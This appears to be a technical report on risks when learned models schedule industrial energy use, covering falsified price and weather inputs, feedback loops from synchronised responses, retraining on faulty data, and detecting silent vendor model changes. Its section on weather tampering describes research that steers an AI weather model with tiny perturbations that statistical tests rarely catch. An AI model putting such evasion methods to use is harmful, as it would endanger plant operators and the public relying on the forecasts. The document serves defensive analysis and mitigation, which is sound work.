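|---|---|---|
| None; the factory runs at a steady rate | 1 MW, then 1 MW | €140 |
| €50 and €90 (honest) | 1.5 MW, then 0.5 MW | €120 |
| €150 and €190 (far too high) | 1.5 MW, then 0.5 MW | €120 |
| €65 and €75 (difference too small) | 1.5 MW, then 0.5 MW | €120 |
| €90 and €50 (reversed) | 0.5 MW, then 1.5 MW | €160 |

A false forecast changes the schedule only if it puts the hours in the wrong order by price. Small false changes seldom do that when real prices differ widely between hours. Kortmann and Cramer found this in the summer months, when midday solar power makes the daily price pattern so strong that some of the saving remained even with the largest changes.

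### Why false temperatures are more dangerous than false prices

In every row of the factory example, the factory uses 2 MWh and never exceeds 1.5 MW. A scheduling program has an objective, such as the lowest cost, and constraints that every schedule must meet, such as maximum power, storage levels and the day's required output. In the factories that Kortmann and Cramer simulated, prices appear only in the objective, so a false price can make the program choose an expensive schedule but not one that violates the constraints.

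Predicted demand is a constraint in the grid simulation, because the scheduled generators have to meet it. A false temperature changes that constraint, so the program schedules too little generation even though the schedule appears safe. The cooling plant's load works the same way. This is why one study measured lost savings and the other measured days on which customers lost power. So the factory results don't contradict the Swiss ones, but they give little reason to think a plant is safe when outside data determine how much of something it needs.

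The important distinction is how a system uses a value, not whether the value is a price or a temperature. The version of the cooling model that learned to credit electricity prices as well as temperature used the formula

load = 2,000 + 75T + 25P.

On a 30 °C day, a false price of €70 instead of €90 would lower the predicted load by 500 kW and leave the plant 300 kW short even after it used its reserve. The factory result also depends on the program having the right limits. If the engineers left out a limit, such as how often a machine can safely start and stop, a false price could lead to a schedule that violates that limit.

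Kortmann and Cramer assumed an attacker with full knowledge of the price model, which a real attacker would seldom have. But they chose the false inputs by a simple method, and noted that a better one might cost the factories more. The 90% figure is therefore not a guaranteed minimum.

### Tampering with weather observations

A weather provider can also unknowingly pass on false data. Weather services combine readings from satellites, aircraft, ships, balloons and ground stations into one estimate of the atmosphere on a global grid, and the weather model starts from that estimate. In April 2025, Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck of the Technical University of Berlin reported in *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting* how small changes to the estimate affected GenCast, Google's AI weather model. They note that satellites operated by countries with conflicting interests supply about 90%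 of the data.

The researchers picked 100 populated places and a random time in 2022 for each. They then altered the weather grid from two days earlier to make GenCast forecast extreme heat, wind or rain that never came. They limited the changes to 0.25% of the standard deviation of the grid's normal error, which they consider less than a single satellite could cause. At this limit, the forecast temperature rose by an average of 24.6 °C. About a third of the limit was enough, on average, to produce a false forecast of extreme heat. The researchers also describe this as changing less than 0.1% of the measurements, but their experiments limited the size of the changes, not the number of values changed.

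The same method could hide real extremes. When the researchers applied it to the European heat wave of 2006, GenCast forecast only 5 to 10 °C around the North Sea. People would notice such a forecast in July, but lowering the forecast by just 1.4 °C would cause a shortage at the cooling plant.

Statistical tests would probably not reveal the tampering. Imgrund and colleagues imagined a defender who knew exactly how much random error the grid normally contains, something no weather service knows. Even this defender would have detected at most about 3% of the false heat, wind and rain forecasts.

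A real attack would be harder than the experiment. The researchers used GenCast's internal values, which are public, but a provider could keep its own model's values secret. They also changed the finished grid rather than the satellite readings that go into it, so they didn't show that false readings would still affect the forecast after being combined with genuine ones. Services issue new forecasts many times before the day arrives, and an attacker would have to distort all of them. The cooling plant uses a forecast from the same morning, which probably leaves less time for a tiny change to grow than the two days in the experiment. The study didn't test a physics-based model in the same way, so it doesn't show whether AI models are easier to mislead.

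Imgrund and colleagues recommended that services delay using AI weather models at large scale unless they can fully trust their data sources. ECMWF's AI ensemble went into operation in July 2025 alongside its physics-based system, but comparing the two is only a limited check for falsified data. The researchers point out that AI models sometimes predict extremes earlier and more accurately, so a disagreement between the systems doesn't prove tampering.

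Arif, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Fails*, also used small changes in a model's starting conditions to steer its forecast towards a chosen outcome. *Adversarial Attacks on Downstream Weather Forecasting Models* (2025) describes false forecasts that make a separate storm-tracking program report the wrong path for a hurricane. The false path has to be smooth, because a zigzag would look suspicious. Like the storm tracker, an industrial scheduler receives a forecast that looks reasonable and has no access to the observations behind it.

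### Recorded cases

People have tampered with official weather instruments, but the known cases differ greatly from the experiments. The US Department of Justice describes a fraud in south-eastern Colorado, where two farmers and others interfered with rain gauges between July 2016 and June 2017. Federal crop insurance paid out when less rain fell than usual, so they made the gauges record less rain than fell. The two farmers received prison sentences and agreed to pay more than $6.5 million.

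A more recent case in Paris is suspected but unconfirmed. On the evenings of 6 and 15 April 2026, the official temperature at Charles de Gaulle airport suddenly rose by 4 °C and 5 °C. The Straits Times' *France probes weather data glitch after surge in Polymarket bets* reports that the second rise took 12 minutes. Other weather stations recorded no similar rise on 6 April, according to Clubic's *L'arnaque la plus improbable de 2026* (2026). Customers of the betting site Polymarket had staked about $1.4 million on the highest temperature in Paris on those two days. The French weather service, Météo-France, inspected the station and filed a police complaint alleging tampering. Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim (2026), in *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets*, report winnings of $14,000 and $20,000 and say that nobody had confirmed the cause.

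If the cooling plant had used the airport's readings, a false rise of 5 °C would have made it schedule 750 kW of cooling that it didn't need. The same error could have made a heating system that protects pipes from freezing supply too little heat. Whoever changed the reading to win a bet would have had no reason to know that either system existed. A plant can therefore be harmed by a fraud aimed at somebody else, even if nobody has a reason to attack it. Ruben Hallali, a meteorologist who reported the Paris readings, told Bloomberg, in an article carried by The Straits Times, that pilots and air traffic controllers use the same data and that errors in it can be dangerous. The news accounts don't mention any aircraft incident.

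*Adversarial Attacks on Downstream Weather Forecasting Models* notes that in 2014, intruders in the computer systems of the US weather agency NOAA disrupted satellite data that weather models use. Such a disruption leaves a plant with missing or late data, not false data.

None of these cases involved a learned model that controlled equipment, and the known motive in Colorado and the suspected one in Paris was money. But the cases do show that people will falsify official measurements for fairly modest sums, and can do so without the detailed knowledge of a model that the experiments assumed. The recorded changes were also much cruder than those in the experiments. A simple plausibility check could catch a rise of 5 °C in 12 minutes, but it would probably miss the experiments' small changes.

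Deliberate tampering can also look like an ordinary fault. In Colorado, tampering with rain gauges first appeared as more than a dozen repair requests across the region. The Colorado Sun (2024) reports that the local weather office didn't understand what was happening until insurance fraud investigators called. Operators at a plant that received a false temperature might record a faulty sensor and replace it, so the maintenance records would contain no sign of an attack.

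## When the system's own actions change the data it receives

Electricity prices and records of past demand, unlike the weather, depend partly on what plants did earlier. When a learned model decides how a plant operates, its output therefore affects its later input, creating a feedback loop. Sculley and colleagues point out that such loops make it hard to predict a model's behaviour before release, and that gradual ones are harder to detect.

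In a direct feedback loop, a model influences which data it is later trained on. Separate systems can also influence each other through the world, which is called a hidden feedback loop. Sculley and colleagues give the example of two investment companies that each use a model to predict share prices. An improvement or a bug in one model changes what that company buys, which can change what the other company does, even if neither knows that the other's model exists.

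### A schedule that limits its own training data

The cooling plant can have a direct loop because its meter never records more load than the scheduled chillers can remove. Suppose afternoons forecast at 28 °C turn out to be 26 °C or 30 °C equally often. The true load is 5,900 kW on the cooler afternoons and 6,500 kW on the hotter ones, and the first model correctly predicts the average, 6,200 kW. Engineers regularly retrain the model using only the loads recorded under the previous version.

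| Model | Prediction (kW) | Chillers running, with reserve (kW) | Load recorded at 26 °C (kW) | Load recorded at 30 °C (kW) | Shortage at 30 °C (kW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6,200 | 6,400 | 5,900 | 6,400 | 100 |
| Retrained once | 6,150 | 6,350 | 5,900 | 6,350 | 150 |
| Retrained twice | 6,125 | 6,325 | 5,900 | 6,325 | 175 |
| After many rounds | 6,100 | 6,300 | 5,900 | 6,300 | 200 |

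Retraining doubles the shortage, although each new model predicts the average of its training records exactly.

Sculley and colleagues suggest adding some randomness to a model's decisions, or keeping part of the data free of its influence. The plant could do both by running every chiller on a few randomly chosen days and training only on those days. This would use extra electricity, and collecting enough records would take longer. Discarding the days when the chillers reached their limit would be a mistake, because only the cooler days would remain and the prediction would fall to 5,900 kW.

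### Seventy-five factories and one price

A hidden loop can develop when many factories respond to the same electricity price. Suppose the factories together cut demand by b megawatts for each €1 rise in the price per megawatt-hour, and the next price rises by c euros for each extra megawatt of demand. If the price is p euros above its balanced level, demand falls by b × p, and the next price deviation is

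−b × c × p.

Say there are 50 factories and each cuts 0.4 MW per euro, so b is 20. If c is 0.04, then bc is 0.8. Now 25 more factories install the same software, which increases b to 30 and bc to 1.2. The table shows what happens after a disturbance raises the price by €10.

| Round | Price deviation with 50 factories (€) | Price deviation with 75 factories (€) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +10 | +10 |
| 1 | −8 | −12 |
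| 2 | +6.4 | +14.4 |
| 3 | −5.1 | −17.3 |

The disturbance dies away with 50 factories but grows with 75, even though the original 50 respond exactly as before. Using less electricity when it is expensive is sensible for each of them.

Price swings can also affect a plant whose operators never intended it to respond to prices. The version of the cooling model that attributes load equally to temperature and price adds 25 kW to its prediction for each euro the price rises. On a 30 °C day, a price €8 below normal lowers the prediction by 200 kW, which uses up the reserve. A price €12 below normal leaves the plant 100 kW short.

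This simple model leaves out the limits on how far real factories can vary their demand. If each can vary it by at most 6 MW in either direction, the swings stop growing but continue, with the price alternating between €18 above and €18 below its balanced level. The model also assumes that every factory responds fully and immediately to the latest price, that nobody anticipates the next one, and that postponed production never has to be made up. Traders who foresaw the swings would probably dampen them, but making up postponed production could enlarge them.

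### Research on real-time electricity prices

Roozbehani, Dahleh and Mitter (2011) analysed a more general version of this loop in *Volatility of Power Grids under Real-Time Pricing*. The grid operator doesn't know how consumers will respond to a price. In the simplest case, it assumes that demand in the next period will equal demand in the last one, and sets the price at the cost of supplying one more unit. Consumers then adjust their use.

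The result depends on price elasticity, the percentage by which a quantity changes when the price changes by 1%. The market settles if the ratio of consumers' elasticity to producers' is always below 1. This ratio equals bc when supply and demand are straight lines. Some markets with a ratio above 1 can also be proved stable using a broader definition of elasticity.

Prices can become erratic well before the ratio reaches 1. Roozbehani and colleagues derived an upper bound on volatility that is proportional to 1 ÷ (1 − ratio), so the bound is four times as high at a ratio of 0.95 as at 0.8. They also simulated a day of five-minute prices. Real-time pricing made volatility 51 times as high in a market where price-insensitive demand was 7.5% of its usual level, and 2.3 times as high in one where it was 70%. The two markets also had different costs, but further simulations confirmed that volatility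 rises as the price-insensitive share falls.

Better demand forecasts helped only to a limited extent. Forecasts that combined several past values could calm small disturbances at ratios up to about 3, but at ratios above 1.05, none of them made the simulated market settle from every starting point.

The analysis assumes that power lines never become congested, generators have no capacity limits and reserves are always sufficient. It also leaves out uncertainty about generation. Roozbehani and colleagues note that responsive consumers may be useful when supply is volatile, so their result isn't a general argument against real-time prices.

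### When repeated retraining settles down

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, developed a theory of predictions that influence the outcomes they are meant to predict. They call a model performatively stable if retraining it on the data that result from its own use gives the same model again. They proved that repeated retraining converges to a unique stable model if

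ε < γ ÷ β.

Here ε is the most that the data can shift for each unit of change in the model's parameters. The loss, the error penalty that training minimises, must curve upwards at least as strongly as γ, and β limits how fast its slope can change as the parameters or data change. For a model that predicts a single number and minimises the squared error, γ and β are both 2, so the condition is ε < 1.

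In the cooling example, lowering the prediction by 50 kW lowers the recorded load by 50 kW on half the days, so ε is 0.5. Retraining therefore settles, and each round halves the remaining distance to 6,100 kW. If the factories respond to a learned price forecast, raising the forecast by €1 lowers the actual price by bc euros, so ε equals bc, and the threshold is again 1. With 75 factories and a balanced price of €50, a forecast of €60 leads to an actual price of €38. If the engineers retrain on that price, the new forecast is €38, which leads to an actual price of €64.40.

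If the condition fails, retraining may still settle, but it is not guaranteed to. In one of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, the outcome is 0 if the model predicts at least one half, and 1 otherwise. Repeated retraining then makes the prediction alternate between 1 and 0 forever. A forecast of congestion on a power line could behave similarly if every factory avoided the hours with a warning and used the hours without one.

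The proof also assumes that the loss, as a function of the model's parameters, curves upwards, which is generally untrue of neural networks. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) replaces this assumption with a condition on the model's predictions and proves that retraining converges under further assumptions. It gives an example in which weakening one of these assumptions makes retraining oscillate between two models.

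A stable model can still be unsafe. The cooling model settles at 6,100 kW, where the shortage is twice what it was at the start. Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively optimal if it has the smallest error on the data its own use produces. For the cooling plant, the performatively optimal model would be even more dangerous. It would predict 5,900 kW, which matches the meter's records exactly on cooler days and is 200 kW below them on hotter days, when the real shortage would be 400 kW. The error understates the shortage because it is measured against the meter, which doesn't record the heat that stayed in the reactors.

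### Batteries and cars that charge together

The best recent evidence of synchronised response comes from homes rather than factories. In *Herding from Uncoordinated Smart Charging of EVs*, Samende, Akshaya and colleagues (2025) collected charging data from 96 British households with electric cars and fed it into simulated local networks of 120 and 205 homes. A charging company had scheduled the cars to charge during the cheap hours of each household's tariff, typically 23:30 to 05:30.

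A new peak appeared at about 01:00. It was about as high as the usual evening peak when 20% to 30% of homes had electric cars, and higher when more homes had them. In the most extreme cases it reached 2.4 to 4 times the evening peak, depending on the network. The cars' positions on the network made almost no difference, which suggests timing was the cause. The charging behaviour was real, but the load on the transformer was simulated.

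An overnight tariff is fixed in advance, so charging doesn't affect the price. In *The overlooked price feedback*, Hirth (2026) examined what happens when charging does affect the price, using a simulation of 100 German households that paid the hourly wholesale price. Half of the households had a home battery. With prices held fixed, the batteries raised the neighbourhood's peak demand by 83%. When charging could raise the price, the peak was 6% lower than without batteries. Electric cars raised the peak by 324% with fixed prices and by 24% when charging could raise the price. Hirth also reviewed 18 earlier simulations of home batteries, none of which let prices respond.

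Hirth (2026), in *An analytical model to explain under which conditions home batteries create new load peaks*, explains the difference with two formulas. If the price is fixed, every battery charges at full power in the cheapest hour. On one December night in the German data, 50 batteries of 4 kW would add 200 kW to about 68 kW of other demand, well above the neighbourhood's old peak of 169 kW. If the price responds, batteries across the country spread their charging until the cheap hours all cost the same. The neighbourhood's highest charging power is then

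s × √(r × E),

where E is the energy that all the batteries take in that night (76 GWh), r is how steeply national demand net of wind and solar power falls and rises around its lowest point (3.9 GW per hour), and s is the neighbourhood's share of the batteries (1 in 190,000). This gives 91 kW, and a total of 159 kW.

If only half as many neighbourhoods had these batteries, fewer would compete for the cheapest hours. Charging in each of those neighbourhoods would rise by a factor of √2 to about 129 kW, for a total of 197 kW. A local cluster of batteries can therefore create a new peak even when the national price responds.

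These results also depend on the market reaching a balance, which Hirth's simulation calculates directly. In practice, a retailer announces prices and households respond. Hirth notes that if one hour is slightly cheaper, identical batteries will all charge in that hour. Once retailers expect this, that hour becomes the most expensive and the batteries switch to another hour. This is another form of the factories' price loop. Hirth's percentages show how large the peaks would be if the market settled, and Roozbehani and colleagues study whether it settles.

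Companies can respond in a similar way within minutes. The Dutch grid operator TenneT publishes a real-time price for imbalances between supply and demand. Firms can earn money by deviating from their schedules in ways that help the grid, which TenneT's *balancing markets* page calls passive balancing. *A congestion-dependent imbalance pricing mechanism for regions allowing passive balancing* (2025) simulated this on part of the Dutch grid and found that simultaneous responses caused unexpected peaks in power flow. Comparable measurements for factories or data centres are hard to find.

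### Whether learning makes synchronisation worse

Synchronisation can happen without machine learning. Cars would charge together if simple timers were all set to the start of a cheap tariff, and the price loop works the same way whether factories follow a learned model or a written rule.

In the most direct comparison, learning did better than fixed rules. *Exploiting Aggregate Feedback for Decentralized Equilibrium Learning in Markov Games* (2026) simulated electricity users who learned how their combined demand affected prices, and compared them with users who followed one of two fixed rules. One rule treated prices as given and considered only the current period. The other switched between high and low consumption according to the supply of renewable power.

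| How users decided | Range of average purchase prices (yuan per kWh) |
|---|---|
| Learned policy | 1.053–1.298 |
| Treating prices as given | 1.043–1.475 |
| Following renewable supply | 0.50–1.50 |

The learned policy also needed 15% less electricity from thermal power stations than the rule that treated prices as given. But the renewable-following rule, which made prices swing most, gave users the highest average reward, so users might prefer it.

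*AI in Charge* offers some support from a large field experiment in real homes. Under a tariff in which AI coordinated car charging, household demand in peak hours fell by 42%. The result doesn't show whether the cars created a new peak at another time. The operator can also learn from the loop. In *Learning to Price Electricity for Optimal Demand Response* (2026), the operator announces the next day's prices, observes how much people use and adjusts its pricing rule.

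In all three cases, the learning or coordination took the combined response into account. A factory model trained on past prices has no information about that response, because the factory was probably too small to affect those prices. If a vendor sells the same model to hundreds of factories, each copy may still treat the price as something the factories can't change.

### Slowing and spreading the response

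Staggering is the simplest remedy. Suppose the 75 factories form two groups that adjust their demand in alternate rounds. Half of the response then reflects the latest price and half the one before, so

next deviation = −(bc ÷ 2) × (latest deviation + previous deviation).

With bc at 1.2, a €10 disturbance is followed by −€6, −€2.40, +€5.00 and −€1.60, and it eventually dies out. In this model, using two groups raises the limit on bc from 1 to 2. But the factories also respond more slowly to a real shortage, cutting 150 MW in the first round after a €10 rise instead of 300 MW.

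Rowland's *The emerging EV overnight demand peak* suggests varying the cheapest car-charging times from home to home, which requires more complicated tariffs. Delaying a shared signal is less promising, because all the users still respond together. According to the energy company Spectral, TenneT temporarily lengthened the delay on its published balancing data from two minutes to five because there were more and more periods in which the grid needed both more and less power. These periods were just as common with the longer delay, and TenneT reversed the change. Many new firms entered the market over the same years, so the effect of the delay itself is uncertain.

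Training on data from several rounds can have the same effect as staggering. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) showed that retraining on data from earlier rounds as well as the latest makes the process settle for a broader class of problems. For the price forecast, averaging the last two rounds gives exactly the formula for two groups of factories. But a model that keeps old data takes longer to adapt to a real change, such as a new power station.

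A rate-of-change limit caps how much each factory can adjust its demand in one round. With a limit of 2 MW, small disturbances still grow when bc is 1.2, but the swings stop growing at €3 instead of €18. The factories also need two rounds to cut 300 MW. The limit has to apply to most of the factories, because one factory slowing down alone barely changes total demand.

A network operator can also limit total charging demand. Samende and colleagues propose giving each charging company a capacity based on past demand and current network conditions. The company earns most by keeping demand between 40% and 70% of that capacity and spreading it over time, and it can lose payment if it goes over. They describe how the scheme would work but don't report how much it reduces the peak. The scheme would also make the charging company depend on one more piece of outside data. Network charges that vary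 on a fixed timetable may do harm, because everyone can respond to the same cheap hours and the price doesn't rise as demand increases. Hirth cites a companion study which found that these charges make local peaks worse.

The loop disappears if a retailer directly controls when each battery charges. The batteries then don't have to react to a published price, and the retailer can spread charging across hours that cost the same. But customers give up some control, and a single mistake in the retailer's software could switch thousands of batteries at once.

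## When outside data or vendors change the model itself

An engineer who approves the cooling plant's scheduler approves a particular formula, load = 2,000 + 150T. If the forecast changes, the result changes too, but the engineer can still calculate the formula's output for any temperature. If somebody replaces the formula with load = 1,775 + 150T, the plant is using a model that the engineer did not approve.

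A model can change after approval in three ways. In scheduled retraining, engineers or an automatic program periodically refit it to newer data, some of it from outside. In continuous learning, the model adjusts itself after each new observation while running. A vendor can also replace a model it hosts remotely or send an update to a device on site. With scheduled retraining, the plant can inspect each new version before using it. Continuous learning doesn't allow this, and the plant may not know when a vendor has changed a hosted model.

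### How a bad week of data gets into a released model

Suppose engineers retrain the scheduler every Monday. They keep the slope of 150, find the constant that best fits each of the last two weeks, and average the two constants. In the second week, a fault at the weather provider makes every forecast 3 °C too warm. The provider fixes the fault on Sunday night.

| Stage | Normal purpose | What happens after the bad week |
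|---|---|---|
| Data intake | Match past forecasts with measured loads | The program stores the warm forecasts beside correct loads |
| Cleaning | Remove missing or impossible values | The warm forecasts stay, because they are believable |
| Fitting | Find the new constant | The average of 2,000 and 1,550 is 1,775 |
| Testing | Compare the old and new versions on a day left out of the fitting | On the bad week's Sunday, the old version is 450 kW too high and the new one only 225 kW too high |
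| Release | Put the better version in control | The new version takes over |

On Monday the forecasts are correct again, but the retrained model predicts 225 kW too little, leaving the plant 25 kW short after it uses its reserve. During the fault, the plant ran more chillers than it needed, which was wasteful but safe. Retraining on that week's data made the error dangerous. The following Monday's training data still includes the faulty week, so a one-week fault causes two weeks of shortages.

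As with a falsified weather archive, the test data had the same fault as the training data. On a day from the first week, the old version would have been exactly right and the new one 225 kW too low. Engineers can therefore catch this kind of fault by keeping a set of older, trusted days for testing. They also need to record which outside data went into each version, so that they know which versions to withdraw when the provider admits to a fault.

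### Learning without a release step

Now suppose the scheduler learns continuously. Each day it moves its constant a tenth of the way towards the value that would have fitted that day exactly. After seven days of warm forecasts, the constant has fallen from 2,000 to 1,765. The plant is 35 kW short on the first day after the repair and 11 kW short on the second, and from the third day the reserve covers the error.

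Continuous learning does less harm than weekly retraining in this example because it also unlearns the fault sooner. But staff never have a finished version to test, because the model they check on Wednesday has changed by Thursday. An assessment therefore has to cover the learning rule and every model it could produce.

*Continual Learning at the Edge* (2025) describes such a system on a factory device that warns of defective products. The system was right 81% of the time when it raised an alarm and 76% of the time when it did not. It always used the latest trained model, a practice the developers planned to change. They were still preparing the system for full deployment.

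### Better on average, worse on the hottest days

A new version of a model can perform worse in the conditions that matter even if all its training data are correct. For example, the scheduler's vendor might retrain the model with extra records from customers in cooler places, then test it on data from 100 summer days at the plant.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Average error on 95 ordinary days | 100 kW | 60 kW |
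| Average error on 5 days above 30 °C | 150 kW, always too low | 350 kW, always too low |
| Average error over all 100 days | 102.5 kW | 74.5 kW |
| Typical shortage on a hot day, after the reserve | None | 150 kW |

The average error falls by 27%, so the new version passes a release test based on the average. Hot days make up only a twentieth of that average, so the improvement on ordinary days outweighs the larger error on hot days. The error on hot days would have to reach 910 kW for the new average to be as bad as the old one.

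A negative flip is a case that the old version of a model got right and the new version gets wrong. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) looked for negative flips in language models that anyone can download. The five main updates they studied raised average accuracy by 4 to 20 percentage points. Yet on one set of programming problems, each new version failed 10 to 17 of the 43 to 125 problems that the old version had solved.

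Weather models provide a closer parallel. *Turning Up the Heat* (2025) compared forecasts for 60 American heat waves. Google's AI model GraphCast was more accurate than a US physics-based model in most places, but it still forecast temperatures that were too low before and during the heat waves, which is the dangerous direction for a cooling plant. More recently, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) found in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* that AI models which forecast a range of outcomes beat ECMWF's physics-based ensemble even on record-breaking heat, in every region they considered. Better average accuracy therefore doesn't have to mean worse forecasts of extremes, but a plant needs to test performance on extremes separately to find out.

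*Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes such tests for users of hosted language models. The user groups test cases by the kind of harm a failure would cause and sets a pass mark for each group. Missing any pass mark blocks the update. In a small manual trial with 25 prompts and seven Claude models, database and login code stayed stable across versions, while tasks that needed a strict output format varied more. The researchers set the pass marks by intuition and say that nobody yet knows how to set them properly.

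Rare conditions make this harder. Suppose a new version's predictions are dangerously low on one hot day in five. It would pass a test on five hot days about a third of the time. To catch it with 95% probability, the plant needs 14 hot days, or nearly three summers' worth. Instead of waiting, engineers can test the model on hot days from old records, or enter an invented forecast of 34 °C and check that it predicts about 7,100 kW.

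### Hosted models that change under the same name

Most of the public evidence on vendors' changes concerns language models. The best-known early study, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, which newer models have since replaced. GPT-4's accuracy in judging whether numbers were prime fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%.

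The GPT-4 result depends heavily on the choice of questions. Half of the numbers were prime, and the June version called almost every number composite. On a test with few primes, the same change could have looked like an improvement. The two versions also had separate labels, so the study showed that updates can make a model worse at some tasks, but it did not show a model changing while its label stayed the same.

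*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to detect unannounced changes to models. Every hour for more than four months, the researchers sent a single letter to 189 endpoints, the addresses at which providers offer particular models, and recorded the probabilities that each model gave to possible next pieces of text. Averaging repeated answers removed most of the random variation, and a lasting shift in the probabilities suggested that the provider had changed something. Monitoring one endpoint this way would cost about 14 cents a year.

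The researchers found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or roughly one per endpoint every 14 months. Of these, 34 affected models with publicly available files, which users might expect to be the most stable. They found none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints, so a provider can evidently keep a model steady. The method can't show whether the model or the equipment running it had changed, or whether the answers got worse. Two providers they contacted declined to give details, and two others did not reply.

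*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) uses questions on which a model is almost evenly split between two answers, because even a tiny change to the model can change which answer it gives. It found lasting changes on 8 of 53 endpoints within 23 days. Together AI's public change log confirmed one of them, showing that the company had redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different model.

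A provider can update the model behind a general name without changing the name, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) explains. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) found that the way ChatGPT models handled long personal conversations through the same interface changed dramatically between mid-August and early October. The usual protection is to use a pinned version name, which the provider promises will always refer to the same model.

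Pinning a model does not hold constant everything that affects its answers. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) measured a pinned Claude model at different times and found that one of its biases had halved while a related one stayed exactly the same. The study concludes that "pinned weights are not pinned behavior", because users can't pin the software and settings the provider uses to run the model.

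*A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), from Claude's developer Anthropic, describes a fault that sent 0.8% of requests for one model to the wrong servers from 5 August 2025. A routine change to how the company distributed traffic then raised this to 16% in the worst hour. Anthropic had tried changes on small groups of users first, but its tests missed the problem. Another fault appeared when engineers removed a workaround they believed was no longer necessary. The workaround had been hiding a deeper bug, much as the cooling model's fitted constant hid the provider's 2 °C error.

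The other account, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, concerns a programming tool. In April 2026, after several weeks of testing had found no loss of quality, the company limited the length of answers by adding an instruction, without changing the model itself. Broader tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation, and the company withdrew the instruction four days after its release.

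These findings don't transfer directly to the cooling plant. Plants use language models mostly in offices, and CISA and ASD's ACSC advise that such models almost certainly should not make safety decisions. Nobody appears to have monitored vendors' load forecasts or set-point services in the same way. But a plant could do so fairly easily, because a numerical model normally gives the same answer to the same input. Each morning, the plant could send the vendor's model test temperatures of 20, 28 and 34 °C and compare the answers with the expected 5,000, 6,200 and 7,100 kW. Any difference would reveal a change, and the 34 °C test could reveal a problem with hot-weather forecasts even in midwinter.

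### Maintaining models on industrial equipment

A model that runs on a device at the plant stays the same until somebody changes it, but updating it takes more work. In *Tiny Machine-Learning Operations within Cyber-Physical Systems*, Scaramuzza and Tamburri (2026) studied a remotely operated vehicle that buries power cables for offshore wind farms. Their model fits in 32 kilobytes on the vehicle and gives up to three minutes' warning of sudden loads on the arm that guides the cable.

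The researchers trained the model on the cables buried so far and tested it on the next one, repeating this for each cable in order. This imitates real retraining, in which nobody has data from the next job. When they inspected the model's weights for a second wind farm, a layer of very dense sand appeared to reduce the risk of sudden loads, but the underlying records showed that this was a coincidence. An automatic retraining program could have released that false rule to operators. The researchers have left detecting when the model is outdated and triggering retraining to future work.

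Other projects have similar gaps. *Seamless Deployment of Machine Learning Inference at the Far Edge* (2026) describes maintenance prediction on factory gateways, but its developers have not yet built the part that retrains the central model and sends new versions to the gateways. *EdgeMLOps* (2025), which covers visual inspection, notes that updating a whole fleet of devices is cumbersome and that returning to an earlier version adds complexity. Published projects therefore provide more evidence about installing a first model than about replacing it safely over ten years.

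Fermilab, the American particle-physics laboratory, has planned how to train, install and update machine-learning models for its accelerator control system, which manages more than 500,000 devices, settings and readings. In *AI-Ready Control System for the Fermilab Accelerator Complex*, Miceli, Gottschalk and colleagues (2026) explain that conditions often drift outside the range an automatic controller can handle, and an expert then has to take measurements and update the controller's settings. They propose running most models on central servers and putting only those that must react within 10 microseconds on field hardware. Models on field hardware take longer to retrain and reinstall, so their errors would take longer to correct.

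### Trials, staged release and rollback

Pinning gives a plant time to test a new version before using it. The cooling plant has to pin more than the formula. IET's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), guidance from a British engineering institution, recommends controlling changes to hardware, data, algorithms, outside software libraries and development tools. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise operators to test first on separate equipment, then on a realistic copy that includes real controllers, and only then in the live plant. They also recommend contracts that let the operator decide when AI features are switched on or off.

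In the live plant, the new version can first run alongside the old one, which still controls the chillers. Both receive the same forecasts, and engineers compare their predictions with the measured load. This test is inexpensive and safe, but it only covers the conditions that occur during the trial, so a November trial can't show how the new version performs on hot days. It also can't show effects that begin only when the new version takes control, such as a schedule that prevents the meter from measuring part of the load.

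Releasing an update in stages limits how many plants a bad update can reach. The faulty software update at the Australian forecast provider affected 34 wind and solar plants at once. A first stage of two plants would have barely disturbed the grid. But a small first stage can miss a fault. If an update causes trouble at one plant in 20, a first stage of ten plants has about a 60% chance of including no affected plants. For changes that might reduce quality, Anthropic now promises soak periods, in which the change runs for a while before wider release. A soak period for a cooling model would have to include hot weather to be useful.

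Rollback means returning to an earlier version of a model, and it can fail if the data have changed since that version was in use. Suppose the weather provider corrects its 2 °C fault and the plant installs a new version fitted to the corrected forecasts. A month later, engineers find an unrelated bug and restore the old version. That version still subtracts 2 °C, so the plant is again 100 kW short. Engineers need to record which version of the feed each model was fitted to, and to test the old model on current data before relying on it. They can roll back a hosted model only while the vendor keeps the old version running.

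The old version can also remain in use for difficult cases. Sheng and Lu tried sending the 10% of questions that seemed most at risk back to the old model. This clearly raised accuracy in one of three examples, by 1.8 percentage points. In the other two, it lost about as many correct answers from the new model as it gained from the old one. The cooling plant has an easier choice because too much cooling is safe. Until the new version has been through a summer, the plant can schedule for the higher of the two predictions. On a typical hot day in the earlier example, it would follow the old version and have no shortage.

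### Changes approved in advance

If every retraining needs a full safety assessment, a plant will retrain very rarely. Assessors can instead review a plan for future changes once. The plan sets out what may change, what data the engineers may use, which tests a new version must pass and when they must roll it back. Only changes outside the plan then need a new assessment. American regulators accept such plans for some medical devices, but whether an industrial regulator would accept one depends on the country and the equipment.

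For the cooling plant, the plan might let each release change the constant by up to 50 kW. That limit would block the version trained on the bad week, which changed it by 225 kW. It would also block a correct update after the plant adds a 400 kW reactor, but people should review a change that large anyway.

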